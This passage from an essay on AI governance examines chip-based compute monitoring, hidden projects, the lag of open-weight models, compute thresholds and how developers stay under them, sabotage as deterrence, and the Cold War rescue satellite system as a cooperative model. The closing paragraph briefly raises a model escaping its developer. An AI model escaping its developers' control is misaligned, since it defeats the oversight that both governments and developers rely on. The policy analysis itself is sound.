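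Even inspectors who are given access may be unable to share what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an unusually close look by an outside evaluator at how far AI is speeding up a developer's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic and METR are on good enough terms for that judgement to be worth something. Chinese and American officials could hardly be expected to accept similarly redacted summaries from each other's inspectors.

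### Hidden projects and the computing they need

Supporters of AI 2040 have a reasonable answer to the fear of secret data centres. The largest sites are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, so they are hard to hide. Inspectors could trace most other chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. AI 2040 estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips this way, according to *Introducing Plan A*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at several billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

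Whether the missing 1.5 per cent matters depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs, and new figures on this appeared on 4 December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. If the world had 20 million chips of the kind in the earlier metering example, 1.5 per cent would be 300,000, and they could perform 10²⁶ calculations in

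10²⁶ / (300,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 830,000 seconds, or about ten days

A project that could take three months would need only 32,000 chips. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, roughly as much as a large factory.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, draws the obvious conclusion that this looks like very bad news for agreements that rely on counting chips. AI 2040 makes research public on the assumption that the only chips able to exploit it are under supervision. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most models and not necessarily the largest, and guessed that one of those had needed 3 × 10²⁶ calculations. If this year's improvements made training about three times as efficient, a new model of the same ability would still need 10²⁶. Limits on computing would keep some force if the truly dangerous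 abilities appeared only in larger models, which nobody knows.

One training run is also only a small part of what a developer does. Researchers try out many ideas on smaller models first, and these experiments need chips too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of the process:

rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for research)^0.45

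A hidden project with as many researchers as an open one but 1.5 per cent of its compute would progress at 0.015^0.45, or 15 per cent, of the open project's speed. This supports the claim in Rodriguez and Cox that a covert project could not keep pace. It is less reassuring if the danger lies in reaching a certain level of capability at all, because a slow project also gets there, and under AI 2040 it could read the others' published research along the way. *Additional research for plan a* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about covert projects and notes that members of the scenario's team had different intuitions.

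If Tadepalli is right, limiting compute is still useful, but governments should limit the total a company uses for research instead of the size of its largest run. The effect is rather weak, though, since halving research compute slows progress by only 27 per cent in this model. If AI tools made researchers four times as productive, a regulator would have to take away about 82 per cent of the compute to cancel the gain.

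### Copies and open weights

China needed years and its own satellite constellation to replace what it had lost in Galileo, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights with only a connection and enough storage. Threshold keys protect weights in storage, but not while a data centre is running them, and some developers publish their weights anyway.

Open-weight models match the leading closed models after a short delay. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a common index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of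 Open Source AI* (2026) estimates an average lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates a lag of six to seven months for cybersecurity.

If the leading closed developers agreed to stop for a year and nobody else did, open-weight developers would catch up in three to seven months if they kept up their pace. Anyone could then download a model as good as the ones on hold. Catching up could take longer, because open-weight developers might slow down without a leader to learn from. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Even so, an agreement among the leading companies alone would gain them months. Gaining years would require the agreement of developers who publish their weights, many of them Chinese, and a downloaded copy cannot be recalled if one of them changes its mind.

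Chips still matter after a model has spread, because running it requires them. A criminal group with a few dozen chips can run some copies of a powerful model, but running millions takes large data centres. Control over compute can therefore limit how many copies of a published model people run, but it does little to prevent harms that need only a few copies, such as advice on making a weapon.

### Standards for a technology that keeps changing

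European grids have run at 50 hertz for generations, so a rule based on that number will still make sense when it takes effect, even if engineers argue about it for three years. AI regulators have based rules on the amount of computing used in a training run, but they have reasons to move that threshold in both directions. Developers spend more on each generation of models, so regulators have a reason to raise the threshold to keep it from covering ordinary ones. They also have a reason to lower it, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing.

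EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise this to 10²⁶. On Kaplan's figures, the higher threshold would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier. MacAskill's draft treaty requires approval only above 10²⁷, at least ten times the calculations used to train those models. If efficiency triples every year, as Nesov's guess for 2026 might suggest, a threshold that takes three years to negotiate would have to start at one twenty-seventh of the level in the first draft.

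A developer can also stay below a threshold without making a weaker product. It can train a large "teacher" model that it never releases, then use the teacher's answers to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. It can let a model reason longer before answering, which adds ability without further training. It can also spread a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing groups of, for example, 128 chips to communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside, which would be enough to serve customers but not to join a large training run. Training methods that need little communication make this limit less effective. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, and that the computers in one project exchanged results only every 38 minutes.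 These models are far smaller than frontier models, and it is unclear whether the method can keep up with them.

Regulators could avoid the problem by limiting what models can do instead of how much computing went into them, but they would need a good measure of ability. Kaplan welcomes OpenAI's proposal to compare how well models predict text, and published Anthropic's results in return, but points out that this measure covers only pre-training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems by trial and error. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

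*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale of AI capability has equal steps. A one-degree rise in Celsius is the same amount of warming at 10 degrees as at 30, but nobody can say whether a rise from 40 to 50 on an AI benchmark is as large an improvement as one from 80 to 90. The grid's surcharge of €2 for each extra millihertz relies on equal steps. An AI regulator could still set a pass mark, which needs only a ranking, but could not sensibly charge by the point.

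Baker and colleagues stress that even if inspectors could measure perfectly and prove that a company followed a technical rule, someone would still have to show that the rule prevents the harm. Grid engineers know what happens when the grid's frequency falls to 47.5 hertz because they have seen it.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists think governments will restrain one another without a treaty. A state that feared a rival's AI project could interfere by anything from quietly corrupting a training run to bombing the data centre. Knowing this, states would not race too far ahead. The idea borrows from nuclear deterrence. It doesn't require anyone's consent, unlike the exchange of exposed data centres in AI 2040.

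The threat is more than theoretical. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report by a former American national security adviser who wants the United States to start preparing drills in response to China's AI development. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centres may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival.

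In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of sabotage lowers the expected prize for cheating. If sabotage destroys a cheat's project with probability *s* and leaves it with nothing, cheating is worth 5 × (1 − *s*), which is less than the 3 from cooperation once *s* exceeds 40 per cent. If the prize is 50, *s* has to exceed 94 per cent. Sabotage therefore deters cheating better when the stakes are moderate than when a government expects a decisive lead. A saboteur could strengthen the deterrent by threatening wider retaliation, but doing so against a nuclear power would be dangerous.

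The threat of attack also depends on computing being concentrated in a few enormous data centres that satellites can photograph. It weakens as the necessary computing shrinks or spreads over many sites. Fear of attack gives governments a reason to bury or disperse their data centres, which would also make them harder to inspect. Engineers often cannot tell at first whether a software fault or sabotage caused a training run to fail, so a government may retaliate for an attack that never happened.

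The concentration of chipmaking is a gentler form of leverage. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make nearly all of the most advanced processors, so a few governments could require every new chip to carry monitoring equipment. Ansari warns that this opportunity is shrinking as China builds its own industry, and that it may last about as long as it takes to develop the equipment. Export controls use the same leverage but may end it sooner by giving China more reason to make its own chips.

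### A rescue system founded by Cold War rivals

Partners in joint control do not have to be allies. In November 1979, agencies from Canada, France, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build Cospas-Sarsat, a satellite system for finding ships and aircraft in distress. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan a month later, but the project went ahead. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in June 1982. That September it picked up the signal of a light aircraft that had crashed in western Canada, and rescuers reached the three people on board.

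The early satellites located a beacon by the change in its pitch, much as a listener can tell when a passing siren is closest. A satellite that approaches a 406-megahertz beacon at 6 kilometres per second receives a frequency that is higher by

406,000,000 × 6 / 300,000 ≈ 8,100 hertz

The difference falls to zero when the satellite is nearest and then becomes negative. The moment it crosses zero gives the beacon's position along the satellite's path, and how fast it changes gives the beacon's distance from that path. Any country's ground station can pick up the data that the satellites relay. The four governments made the project a permanent programme by treaty in 1988. It has since helped rescue tens of thousands of people, and Russia and the United States are still members.

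Cospas-Sarsat is close to a pure coordination game. Each party runs its own satellites and ground stations, so none has to give up control. A common frequency let Soviet satellites find American pilots and vice versa. A party that withheld data would endanger its own sailors and gain nothing, and sharing a distress signal reveals no technology.

Rivals have also cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The inspectors could measure and, if necessary, X-ray what came out. Missiles could be counted, were too large to slip past the inspectors, and could not be sent over a network. The treaty collapsed in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a forbidden missile.

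Some AI problems have payoffs more like those of the rescue system. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains when a model escapes from its developer or criminals steal one, and each could help the other find the copies. The incident channel the two governments announced in 2026 could serve this purpose, as long as developers do not conceal such losses.
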